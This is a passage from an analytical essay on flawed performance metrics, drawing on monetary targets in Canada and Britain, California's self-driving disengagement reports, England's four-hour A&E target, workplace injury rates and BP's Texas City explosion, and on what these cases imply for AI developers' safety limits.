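The Bank of Canada used a narrower measure, M1, which consisted of cash and demand deposits (money that customers can withdraw at any time) at the main banks. As the Cleveland Fed's *Canada's Money Targeting Experiment* (1998) explains, inflation was above 10 percent at the start of 1975, and in November Governor Gerald Bouey announced that the bank would gradually slow the growth of M1. He hoped that meeting the early targets would make people believe the later ones.

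In the early 1980s, businesses found ways to keep less money in demand deposits, and banks offered accounts that combined features of savings and chequing accounts but fell outside M1. *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy* estimates that these changes reduced the demand for M1 by about 15 percent. If the central bank had wanted M1 to grow by 6 percent a year for two years, from 100 to about 112, a shift of that size would have left M1 at about 96, even with the economy growing exactly as planned. To raise M1 to 112, the central bank would have had to cut interest rates sharply while inflation was still high. M1 would have made policy look too tight, the opposite of the error in Britain, where £M3 made it look too loose.

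On 8 December 1982, Bouey told a Senate committee about his speech the week before, in which he had said that the bank no longer had a target for M1. He notes in *Statement prepared for the appearance of Gerald K. Bouey* (1982) that some people took this as a change in the direction of policy, while those who had followed the bank more closely did not. *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy* quotes him as saying "We did not abandon M1, M1 abandoned us", which omits that the bank had chosen M1 in the first place.

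Canada had no new numerical target ready and adopted an inflation target only in 1991. Laidler (2010), in *Passive Money, Active Money, and Monetary Policy*, accepts that institutional changes make narrow measures of money unreliable as formal targets, but argues that the Bank of Canada should still pay them more attention. A measure like M1 can be too unstable to serve as a limit and still be useful to officials who read it alongside other evidence.

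### Did targeting break the number?

Goodhart's explanation for the failure of £M3 is that the relation collapsed because the authorities put pressure on it. The other explanation is that banking was changing anyway, so £M3 would have become a poor guide even without a target.

The corset is the best evidence for Goodhart's explanation. It charged banks for a particular kind of deposit, and they rearranged their business to avoid paying. As a result, the published figures understated the growth of credit while the corset was in force and overstated it after the corset was removed. If a score jumps after a penalty is removed, a regulator has good reason to think that people had been holding it down to avoid the penalty.

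But the corset can't explain what happened later. In March 1981, Howe told Parliament that the distortions had largely disappeared and that £M3 would "from now on be a better measure". If the corset had been the main trouble, £M3 should have become a reliable guide again, and Lawson would have had no reason to suspend it four years later. After June 1980, no bank paid a penalty for excessive growth in £M3. Banks were now freer to compete for deposits and loans, and since the end of exchange controls in 1979 their customers had been free to move money across borders. These changes would have altered what £M3 measured even if the Treasury had not been targeting it.

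The order of events also supports the second explanation. Goodhart described relations that had broken down by 1975, and *The long road to 1981* finds that the British authorities seemed to care little about any form of monetary control until 1974. Some of the breakdown in Britain therefore probably happened before there was a serious target to cause it.

Neither explanation fully fits Canada. According to *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy*, many economists at the time thought that financial innovation usually came from deregulation, but Canada's did not. Canadian firms had no reason to care whether M1 met its target, but they did have a reason to avoid demand deposits, which paid little or no interest when rates elsewhere were high. Those rates were high partly because the central bank was fighting inflation, so the policy behind the target may have helped to undermine it. That would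 be an example of Goodhart's law, even though nobody was gaming the number.

A direct test would compare £M3 with measures of money that the government was not targeting before 1982. If only £M3 lost its relation to spending, that would point to the target as the cause, whereas if all the measures did, that would point to changes in banking. On the evidence here, pressure on the banks explains much of the jump in 1980, and changes in banking better explain why £M3 did not recover.

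A regulator replacing a metric that people gamed should look for one that is harder to manipulate. If the metric failed because the activity itself changed, even a replacement that nobody can manipulate will go out of date, so the regulator needs to set a date for reviewing it.

### Miles per disengagement

In 2014, California began requiring companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report *disengagements* to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year, along with the miles they had driven. Test cars usually have a safety driver at the wheel, and a disengagement occurs when that driver takes over from the automated system, whether the driver or the system initiates it.

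California wanted the reports to show what difficulties the cars encountered, but the public used them to judge which company was ahead by dividing each company's miles by its disengagements. Sherwood News' *Waymo leads way on autonomous vehicles* is one of many articles that ranked companies this way. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* points out that almost no other state required companies to report on their tests, so people often treated California's reports as the only source of information. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

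The figures for 2019 show how little some of these comparisons meant.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1,450,000 | 0.076 | about 13,200 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 0.082 | about 12,200 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 10.6 | about 94 |

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has a slightly better rate than Cruise, then owned by General Motors, but the difference could be due to chance. The rates come from only about 110 disengagements for Waymo and 68 for Cruise. With counts that small, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.012, twice the one in the table. The gap between those companies and Aurora is far too large to be luck, but Aurora may have been testing on harder roads or telling its drivers to take over sooner.

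A company's choice of routes can greatly change its disengagement score. Suppose a car needs help once every 1,000 miles in a city centre and once every 50,000 miles on a quiet highway. If a company drives 10,000 miles on each, it will have about 10.2 disengagements, or one every 1,960 miles. If it drives 2,000 miles in the city and 18,000 on the highway, it will have about 2.4, or one every 8,500 miles. The second score is more than four times as good with the same car. Sherwood News notes that companies could drive easy miles in California and do their more complicated testing elsewhere, where nobody counted disengagements.

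The disengagement figure also depended on how companies reported it. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls it a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. When the DMV proposed stricter rules in 2025, it specified that companies must report a disengagement even if a later simulation showed it was unnecessary, which suggests that some had been leaving such cases out.

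VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* describes a year in which Cruise changed both its technology and its testing procedures. Cruise drove 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019, and its totals for the year imply about 20,000 in the second half. Cruise attributed the improvement to both changes, but the published figures don't show how much came from each.

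### What the companies said about their own scores

In January 2020, Cruise's chief technology officer, Kyle Vogt, called for a safety metric other than disengagements (GM Authority, *GM Cruise Co-Founder and CTO Kyle Vogt Says It's Time for New*, 2020). He said that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists or out of caution, and that the metric was pushing companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places (Jalopnik, *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*). Waymo said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" (The Verge Today, *California DMV self-driving car disengagement report data*).

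The companies were less critical of the metric when their results were good. Waymo had publicised its own rise from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement, as Robohub reports. A year after Vogt's complaint, Cruise announced that it had averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020 and more than 60,000 in the second half of the year, according to The Robot Report (2021). Vogt's point about easy roads is still convincing, and a company that published no figure would have looked as if it had something to hide. But a regulator couldn't judge the metric by asking the companies that performed best on it, because they both criticised and advertised it.

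The companies said less about a more dangerous incentive, which was to delay takeovers. A safety driver who takes over early prevents accidents but worsens the score. A company that cared too much about miles per disengagement could encourage its drivers to wait a little longer, which would improve the published figure but make testing more dangerous.

### How California replaced the reports

The metric also became less relevant as companies removed safety drivers and moved from testing to commercial service. A car with nobody at the wheel can't hand control to a safety driver, so it may stop in the road instead. From 2021 the DMV received reports of driverless cars doing this, and in December 2022 the federal road safety agency opened an investigation into such incidents at Cruise. Cruise had recently advertised one of the best disengagement records in the state. Disengagement reports also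 left out cars operating under deployment permits, the stage that follows testing.

The California DMV at first planned to keep disengagement reports. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (April 2025) proposed making them monthly and standardising their categories. Companies objected that many disengagements happen for routine reasons. They preferred to report failures of the driving system, a category the DMV had already defined for deployed vehicles in the same draft. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) accepts their argument and says that disengagements are no longer "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance.

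California adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, and the DMV's *AVIM 2026-001 Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August as the start of monthly reporting. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* replaces the old number with several others.

| New report | What it counts | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by a test driver after a fault that stops the system from driving reliably | Bad decisions by software that is working as designed |
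| Immobilisations | Driverless cars that stop and need someone to move them | Dangerous driving that doesn't end in a stop |
| Hard braking | Sharp slowing on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | Sharp slowing on most residential streets |
| Collisions and miles | Crashes, and the distance driven | Near misses |

The system-failure report is the closest successor to the disengagement report, and its main weakness is that someone has to decide why the driver took over. If a car drifts towards a cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel, the company might call it a software fault or a precaution. Such a case was harder to leave out under the old rules. But the new rules don't let companies omit a failure just because a simulation suggests nothing bad would have happened.

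Hard braking is more difficult to reclassify because it is defined by measurements. A car must slow by at least 3 metres per second, and its deceleration must exceed 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The DMV's first draft applied a similar threshold to all public roads. After companies commented, the department limited it to faster roads, reasoning that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there and that much sharp braking is harmless. Both points are reasonable, but cars are also likely to meet children on foot on city streets with a 25 mph limit.

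Crashes per mile would be much closer to what the public cares about, and the new reports include both crashes and miles. But serious crashes are rare. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and all the test cars in California together covered about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Even a fleet five times as dangerous as human drivers would most likely have had no fatal crash over that distance. Minor crashes are more common, but human drivers leave many of theirs unreported, which makes them look safer than they are. A fair comparison must also match the roads, the weather and the time of day, and a company making the comparison has an interest in choosing a human figure that its cars can beat.

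The DMV was probably right to make the change. It removed a number that rewarded easy routes and late takeovers, and it will collect more information more often, including on cars in commercial service. But the argument it accepted in 2026 had been public since 2020, and companies with an interest in the outcome had made it. The department would have had a stronger case if it had required both kinds of report for a year. Anyone could then have seen which takeovers the new definition left out and compared the new figures with the twelve years of old ones.

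### What allowed officials to drop the number

In Britain and Canada, people could see that money supply targets were failing because they had a separate measure of the goal. Governments publish inflation figures every month, so when £M3 grew quickly and inflation later fell, anyone could see the conflict. In California, people could see crash reports, and cars stopped in the road that no disengagement report mentioned. Without such a measure, an AI developer's safety score could fail for a long time before anyone outside the company noticed.

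Officials can drop a metric more easily when they have a replacement, because they don't have to defend having nothing. California kept disengagement reports for twelve years, then dropped them about a year after proposing to expand them, once companies had pointed to an alternative already in the draft. But Canada dropped M1 more than eight years before it had another numerical target. Bouey could do this because he still aimed to lower inflation and could tell the Senate that the direction of policy had not changed. A company that drops a safety limit without leaving another commitment in its place can't make the same argument.

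Someone must also have the authority to end the target, and it matters whether that person's own success depends on it. The DMV's officials were not competing for the best disengagement rate, and they still had to publish their reasons and invite comments before changing the rule. Howe was missing a target he had set himself, which gave him a reason to drop it, but doing so would have looked like giving up the fight against inflation. He changed its starting point and added other measures instead, and his successor suspended it. An AI company's executives are much closer to Howe's position than to the DMV's.

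## Keeping a flawed target, from emergency waits to injury rates

Governments eventually gave up sterling M3 and California's disengagement reports, but other public metrics have stayed in use despite equally damaging evidence. England still has a target for dealing with emergency patients within four hours, although hospitals gamed it and now miss it by a wide margin. There is good evidence that the target saved lives anyway. Many American companies still judge safety by an injury rate that mostly reflects chance, and the managers of an oil refinery took false comfort from it before an explosion.

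### England's four-hour target

The British government announced the target in 2000, and it came into force in all English public hospitals in 2004. The clock starts when a patient arrives at the emergency department (A&E) and stops when the patient goes home, moves to a ward or leaves for another hospital. Hospitals at first had to meet the limit for 98 percent of patients. The government relaxed this to 95 percent in November 2010.

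Managers had strong reasons to comply. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that some managers lost their jobs over poor waiting times. In 2011–12, a hospital that fell below 95 percent in any week paid about $300 for every patient who had stayed too long, more than twice the roughly $140 it earned from treating an average patient. A hospital with 2,000 patients a week would pay nothing if 100 of them stayed too long, but about $30,300 if 101 did.

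Hospitals installed software that warned staff when a patient had waited a certain time, such as three hours, and most departments employed people to track waiting times. A medical student quoted in the paper complained that a patient's name would light up "like a Christmas tree" and managers would then come wanting the patient moved anywhere else. A nurse remembered people spending 12 hours on trolleys before the target. Hospital records show a very large spike in departures right at four hours.

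Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, describe the English system as targets combined with "an element of terror" and compare it to Soviet planning. In their view, it assumed that the measured part of a service could represent the whole, and that gaming and measurement errors didn't matter. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, they argue that because of gaming, neither the government nor the public can tell what it means when a hospital reports meeting its targets. The hospital may be doing well in every respect, including those nobody measures, or it may have neglected patients the target doesn't cover, moved people to a ward before treating them properly, or recorded false times.

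The spike at four hours fits all of these explanations, so choosing between them required finding out what happened to the patients afterwards.

### What happened to the patients

Gruber and colleagues estimated the target's effect from the spike in departures just before four hours. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from one ten-minute period to the next, so the surplus just before four hours and the shortage just after it show roughly how many patients left sooner because of the target. They used this method because the government had introduced the target everywhere, which left no hospitals without it for comparison, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before 2004.

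Suppose 8,000 patients leave in the last few minutes before the limit, but a smooth curve would predict only 5,000. The other 3,000 would have left later without the target. If 2 percent of the 5,000 and 4 percent of the 3,000 would normally die within 30 days, we would expect 100 + 120 = 220 deaths. If only 200 of the 8,000 die, the target has probably prevented about 20 deaths.

This reasoning fails if staff hurried the healthier patients and left the sicker ones waiting. Gruber and colleagues found little meaningful difference between the hurried patients and the others in the characteristics that hospitals had recorded, but they could not check for unrecorded differences.

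Gruber, Hoe and Stoye estimate that the four-hour target shortened stays by 21 minutes, or 8 percent, for the patients it affected. Patients whose stays it cut from over four hours to under four left 59 minutes sooner on average. They also estimate that deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent among affected patients, and the journal version (2023) gives the same figure. If, hypothetically, 2 percent of these patients would otherwise have died, a 14 percent fall would save 28 lives in every 10,000. After a year the reduction was only 3 percent, mainly because more patients had died by then with or without the target. The number of lives saved had shrunk only slightly.

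The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, and the additional patients received so little treatment on the wards that many were probably admitted only to meet the target. These admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 percent.

The shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, seem to have reduced deaths. Gruber and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing groups of patients. The target shortened waits by different amounts for patients with more and less severe conditions, but raised their chances of admission about equally. For patients who arrived when the wards were full and when they were quieter, it shortened waits about equally but raised the chances of admission by different amounts. The effect on deaths varied strongly with severity and not with crowding, as the effect on waits did.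 Most of the reduction was also in conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment.

The fall in deaths rules out falsified departure times alone as the explanation for the spike, because falsifying records would not have reduced deaths. It also supports Bevan's argument in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that the targets had brought real improvements, against James Gubb's complaint that they drew attention away from underlying problems.

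The study does not settle whether the whole regime was worthwhile. Its method measures how the incentive affected patients near the limit, given the computers and staff that hospitals already had. If doctors left other patients waiting so they could attend to someone who had waited three hours and fifty minutes, the study could miss the harm to those other patients.

### A limit that hospitals no longer meet

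In 2019 NHS England, which runs the health service, proposed replacing the target with a group of other measures. But 95 percent is still the standard in the NHS Constitution, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). Hospitals as a whole last met it in 2013–14, and NHS England has set lower interim levels since 2023.

| Level | Due | Result |
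|---|---|---|
| 95% | Every year | 95.7% in 2013–14, lower in every year since |
| 76% | March 2024 | 74.3% |
| 78% | March 2026 | 77.1% |
| 85% | 2028–29 | 74.9% in 2025–26, the latest full year |

Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* (2026) also lists an objective of 82 percent in the current planning framework. The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026) reports that hospitals narrowly missed a 78 percent target. NHS England's announcement of that month's result, *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026), called 77.1 percent the best performance since July 2021 and did not mention the 78 percent target. Still, these targets were all above hospitals' performance at the time, so meeting them required some improvement, whereas meeting xAI's limit on lying did not.

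The more serious problem is that the score counts a stay of four hours and one minute the same as a stay of thirty hours. If a bed becomes free and is needed by both a patient who arrived 3 hours and 50 minutes ago and one who has waited 11 hours, only giving it to the first improves the score. Few patients stayed longer than four hours when hospitals were meeting the target, but in 2025–26, 39 percent of patients in the major departments did.

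The share of patients who stay 12 hours or more has risen from about 3 percent before the pandemic to about 10 percent. The National Audit Office estimates that more than 500,000 people waited over 24 hours in 2025. It cites an official analysis in which people who waited 12 hours or more were twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who waited two. Sicker patients may wait longer for a bed, so waiting may not have caused all of that difference. The target may do less good now than Gruber and colleagues found, because so many patients have waited past the point where it gives hospitals a reason to hurry. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, which represents emergency doctors, did not welcome the goal of 85 percent or the plan behind it. In *NHSE’s three-year healthcare plan ‘offers no meaningful roadmap’ to tackle long waits* (2025), it noted that 85 percent is still far below 95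 percent.

The national figure can also improve without any department becoming faster. Minor injury units and specialty units, such as those for eye care, meet the limit for about 96 percent of patients, while major departments meet it for about 61 percent. The overall figure of 74.9 percent implies that major departments see about three patients in five. If that share fell to half, the national figure would rise to about 78 percent.

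Officials sometimes leave out the percentage and report the number of patients seen within four hours. The full title of NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) adds "within four hours". In November a medical director said that the number of patients seen within four hours was high, and NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026) gives no percentage. About 21 million of the 28 million visits in 2025–26 (74.9 percent) met the four-hour target, nearly as many as all the visits in 2011–12. Because demand has grown so much, hospitals can set records for the number of patients seen on time while a quarter of their patients wait more than four hours.

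Wales, which has its own health service and a similar target, has corrected how it measures waits. In October 2026, the Welsh Government's *Cabinet Minister for Health and Care response to latest NHS activity* (2026) announced the end of "clinical exceptions", so hospitals must now count all the time a patient spends in the department, including observation, recovery and waiting for transport. Like OpenAI's move to harder tests, this will probably make the published figures look worse.

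### An injury rate for a hundred workers

American companies have measured workplace safety for about half a century by the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR:

TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 / hours worked

An incident is recordable if a work-related injury or illness requires more than first aid, or leads to loss of consciousness, days off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. The rate is the number of recordable incidents per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred people working full time put in about that many hours a year, so the rate is roughly the percentage of workers who have a recordable injury or illness in a year. It gives a cut that needs four stitches the same weight as a death, and it leaves out near misses, such as a steel beam that falls and just misses someone.

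At a site with 100 workers, one injury raises the injury rate from 0 to 1.0, and a second raises it to 2.0. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) calculated what would happen at such a site if its true long-run rate were 1.0 and its safety never changed.

| Injuries in the year | Published rate | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 37% |
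| 2 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 6% |
| 4 or more | 4.0 or more | 2% |

Two equally safe sites of this kind would publish different rates in about seven years out of ten. One injury in a year shows only that a site's true rate probably lies between 0.18 and 5.66. An increase to two injuries the next year would not be statistically significant.

Larger companies have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Hallowell and colleagues compare a company that had 7 incidents in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, with one that had 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. Chance could easily explain the difference, even though the second company looks nearly twice as safe. Many companies publish rates to two decimal places, but to establish that a rate is 1.0, and not 0.9 or 1.1, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year.

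The authors then examined 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They attributed 96 to 98 percent of the variation in the rate to chance, and found that a company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate reasonably predicted its future rate. Companies can still influence injuries. Better training could halve a company's true rate, but the published rate might take years to reflect the change.

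They also found no association between the injury rate and deaths. This contradicts an old assumption, usually drawn as a pyramid, that minor and fatal accidents have the same causes and occur in fixed proportions, so preventing minor accidents also prevents deaths. But SHP's *Safety Metrics* cites research on American mines that used a very large dataset and found strong evidence that traditional injury measures predict deaths. The two findings may be compatible, because deaths are so rare that a study of ten companies could miss a modest relation that would show up in a whole industry's records, and mining may differ from construction. Under either finding, a single company could not infer from one year's low injury rate that its workers were less likely to be killed.

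### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 170. The CSB, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review, and the company set up and paid for a panel led by the former Secretary of State James Baker.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which means preventing accidents such as falls and cuts, from *process safety*, which means controlling dangerous materials and pressures through sound equipment, working alarms and careful maintenance. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* reports that BP had made real progress on personal safety. But the trade journalist Izundu quotes the panel's conclusion that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety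 performance". The panel found "material deficiencies" in the safety of BP's five American refineries. Because BP had paid for the review, this unfavourable finding is more credible than a favourable one would have been.

A refinery's injury rate can fall while its risk of a deadly explosion rises. In a hypothetical refinery, 2,000 workers put in 4 million hours a year and have 20 recordable injuries, a rate of 1.0 per 200,000 hours. Better gloves and handrails halve the injuries, so the rate falls to 0.5. In the same period, managers postpone repairs, and the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Expected deaths from explosions rise twentyfold, from 0.015 to 0.3 a year, but in 49 years out of 50, on average, there is no explosion and managers see only the lower injury rate.

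This can happen without anyone cheating. The injury rate at such a refinery is correct, and fewer people are getting hurt, but it is a mistake to treat the rate as evidence about the condition of the pipes.

The CSB called on BP's executives to improve their reporting of incidents and use new indicators. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade body, issued a standard with four tiers of process-safety indicators. The first two count unplanned releases of material, with the more serious ones in the first. The third counts warning signs, such as pressure exceeding its safe limit or a relief system activating. The fourth covers how well staff keep up routine safety work, such as completing inspections on time.

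Companies use these indicators alongside the injury rate, which they keep for its original purpose of counting injuries. The lower tiers are useful because warning signs and late inspections are common enough to reveal a change within months, while a refinery may go decades without a major explosion. They are also easier to game, since a manager can tick off an inspection that nobody did properly. Serious releases are harder to hide, but they are rare. Companies also report them per 200,000 hours, so a small plant's figure will fluctuate about as much as its injury rate does.

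### What keeps such numbers alive

Two years after Hallowell and colleagues published their results, the engineering consultancy Exponent (2023) still described the injury rate as the predominant standard in construction. American law requires many employers to record injuries, but the regulator never required businesses to compare themselves with one another by injury rate. Businesses chose to do this, and several things now make it hard for them to stop.

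Contracts and pay are probably the most important reasons for keeping the injury rate. Clients use it to select contractors, companies use it to judge managers, and it can affect insurance premiums. Suppose a client accepts only contractors that had no recordable injury last year, and all the applicants have 100 workers. A contractor with a true rate of 0.5 will qualify 61 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 2.0 only 14 percent of the time. The rule favours safer firms when the difference is that large, so Hallowell and colleagues are a little too strict in advising against any use of the rate to compare contractors. But contractors with true rates of 1.0 and 1.2 will qualify 37 and 30 percent of the time, so with differences that small the client is mostly rewarding luck.

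The same rule gives a contractor with one doubtful injury a strong reason to record it as first aid. SHP warns that misclassification and under-reporting make such rates unreliable. A contractor that thinks the number is meaningless must still report it or lose the work. Its clients could drop the requirement, but a client that did so just before a fatal accident would find the decision hard to defend.

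People also keep a metric so that they can compare the present with the past, which can be a good reason. Anyone can see how far English emergency care has declined since 2013–14 because the four-hour measure remained in use. But NHS England has stopped collecting some of the data that would help explain the waits. Until 2020 it recorded the reasons for every delay in discharging patients who were well enough to leave hospital. It now does so only for patients who have been there for at least seven days. The National Audit Office complains that no national data show how well patients progress through a hospital, although blockages on the wards are a main cause of the waits in A&E.

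Comparison over time is a reason to keep publishing a number, but not to keep paying bonuses on it. A company could keep reporting its injury rate, with the margin of error, and base its managers' pay on something else.

Familiarity also helps keep a flawed target in place. Patients and ministers facing questions in Parliament can understand a four-hour limit without training. Specialists form habits too. Hallowell and colleagues admit that they had often used the injury rate in their earlier research to measure whether a safety practice worked.

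Critics of the injury rate have not agreed on what should replace it. CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR* offers several options, including a measure that accounts for how severe injuries are and one that checks whether workers are protected from hazards with enough energy to kill them. These look more closely related to deaths than the injury rate does, but a client that wants to compare fifty contractors needs all fifty to use the same measure. The CSRA is a research alliance that Hallowell directs and construction companies fund. Because it promotes its own alternatives, it has an interest in discrediting the old rate, though anyone can check the arithmetic about small numbers.

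### When keeping the number was justified

All of these pressures would act on good metrics as well as bad ones, so we can't use them to judge whether it was right to keep a number. The four-hour target and BP's injury rate differed in what improving the score achieved. Waiting in an emergency department was itself dangerous, so a manager who cared only about the clock still helped a patient with a heart attack by getting them to a specialist an hour earlier. A BP manager who reduced falls prevented injuries but did not reduce the risk of an explosion.

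The two cases also differ in what people concluded from the number. BP could have kept its injury rate as a count of injuries without harm. The rate became dangerous when managers took it as evidence about a different risk and gave too little attention to direct evidence about that risk. A hospital manager who inferred from a good four-hour score that surgery was safe would have made the same mistake.

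In England, hospitals and the national statistics office recorded deaths whether or not a patient had left on time, so Gruber and colleagues could test the waiting-time target against a measure that nobody had tried to meet. At BP, the most convincing evidence against the company's interpretation of its injury rate came from the explosion.

The mortality study does not prove that the officials who kept the target had judged well. They kept it for well over a decade before the 2019 paper, while doctors complained about gaming and nobody could say whether patients were living longer because of it. They turned out to be right about patients near the limit, but they could have been wrong all that time without knowing it. The study also does not justify keeping the target indefinitely. Many patients now wait more than four hours, so an official who defends the target in 2026 needs to know whether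 it still shortens dangerous waits, or whether hospitals are meeting the interim levels with the patients who are easiest to move. Repeating the study with current records, and looking separately at people who wait more than 12 hours, would help to answer that.

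## Deciding whether to keep, repair, replace or drop a metric

Good evidence that a metric is flawed isn't enough to decide what to do with it, because every alternative has flaws too. Pachocki would still base industry limits partly on one imperfect number, while Ulurmak and Kurban advise against any single safety score. How long a developer should keep a flawed metric depends largely on which of them is right.

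### The case for one imperfect number

The argument for a single number has three premises:

1. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a judgement.
2. Competitors can coordinate on a number, because each can see whether the others are keeping to it.
3. A company finds it harder to reinterpret a fixed number once it becomes inconvenient.

If all three are true, an imperfect limit may do more good than a better-informed judgement that nobody outside the company can verify.

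The first premise holds only if outsiders can take the measurement themselves. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it, but they need OpenAI's permission to test it on OpenAI's private code. Confirming a score also doesn't confirm what people infer from it. For example, an inspector could have confirmed BP's injury count without learning anything about the condition of its pipes.

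The second premise is the strongest, because a number can be useful for coordination without being exactly right. If several developers would each wait for better monitoring provided the others did, a limit of 0.69, 0.70 or 0.71 would work about equally well. An agreement to wait "as long as is wise" would not work, because nobody could tell when a rival had stopped waiting. But the limit restrains only those who accept it, and Hindustan Times questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would do so. It also restricts some companies more than others. A company that excels at post-training could keep improving its products after its base model reached 0.70, while a rival that relied on better base models would have to stop. Each company therefore has a reason to favour the metric that restricts it least.

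The third premise is too optimistic, since xAI broke its 50 percent limit on lying with a score of 71.9 percent and later deleted the limit. A numerical limit can't stop a company from breaking its commitment, but it makes the breach much harder to deny. When critics accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, the argument was about what a sentence meant.

### Rewarding one task and losing another

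Critics reply that people put their effort into whatever is measured and neglect the rest. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled when this happens. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker will do some work for a fixed wage. A bonus for a measured task increases effort on that task, but it reduces effort on the unmeasured ones if the tasks compete for the worker's time and attention.

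For example, an engineer on a fixed salary might spend 20 hours a week raising a model's refusal score and 20 hours looking for dangers that no test covers. If she is offered a bonus for raising the score, she spends ten more hours on the score and five fewer on the search. If an hour of either activity is worth $100 to the company, it gains $1,000 from the extra work on the score and loses $500 from the shorter search. If an hour of searching is worth $300 instead, the company loses $1,500 from the shorter search and is $500 worse off even before it pays the bonus, though the published score rises in both cases.

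Each extra hour on the score here displaces half an hour of searching. If the company can measure work on the score without error, the model gives the best bonus as:

best bonus per hour = value of an hour on the score − ½ × value of an hour of searching

The best bonus is $50 an hour when an hour of searching is worth $100, and zero when it is worth $200. Measurement errors reduce the best bonus further if the worker dislikes risk.

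In the extreme case, the worker finds an hour of either task equally tiring, so any bonus for the measured task draws all her effort to it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should then pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, so a builder can't easily save time by doing it badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that homeowners' frequent design changes, which would invalidate a deadline, may also explain why renovation contracts rarely include such rewards.

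The model therefore supports the critics only where the tasks compete. If the work that raises the refusal score also makes it easier to search for unknown dangers, a bonus for the score can increase both. For tasks that do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured ones in one job and the others in another. A developer could pay one team according to the score and have a second team, on fixed salaries, look for dangers the score doesn't measure.

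In the model, an employer can encourage one task by making a competing task less rewarding. If developers agreed to a limit on perplexity and stopped improving their base models beyond a certain point, post-training would become a better use of their researchers and chips. The limit could therefore speed up progress that perplexity doesn't measure.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The critics also claim that a company that stays within a limit takes false comfort from it. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) studied a related error they call *surrogation*, in which managers act as though a measure were the goal it stands for. For example, a manager responsible for keeping customers happy may come to care only about the survey score. In two experiments, managers were more prone to this when their pay depended on a single measure of a goal than when it depended on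 several.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* that managers who chose the strategy themselves were less likely to confuse the measure with the goal, but deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not help.

Surrogation differs from gaming because the person honestly believes the score, so looking for cheats won't reveal it. BP's managers seem to have made this kind of mistake. The experiments were about business strategy, so they are only suggestive about engineers or regulators who read safety scores. Still, they give a reason not to base executives' bonuses on one safety score, and some reason to doubt that a meeting about the score's weaknesses would be enough to keep staff from over-trusting it.

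Heim and Koessler advise using compute limits only as a first filter. Using a limit this way avoids some of the false comfort, though a developer may still advertise a model below the limit as safe.

### Why measures wear out

A number that deserved its place at first may not deserve it for long. In 1994 Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued that measures of performance tend to run down, so that they no longer distinguish good performers from bad ones. Organisations then adopt new measures, which often correlate only weakly with the old ones. van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, summarise the four processes that Meyer and Gupta hold responsible:

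- Everyone really does improve, so the measure no longer picks out poor performance.
- People learn what it covers and concentrate on that, or manipulate it.
- Better performers replace the poor ones, which leaves little difference to measure.
- Organisations ignore the differences that remain.

These processes can all leave models with nearly identical scores, but they call for different responses. If developers stop releasing models that fail a test, every released model will pass. The test is still useful because it keeps the failing models off the market, just as a brake test is useful even when nearly every car passes. A metric that no longer ranks models can still work as a limit, provided that a dangerous model would fail it.

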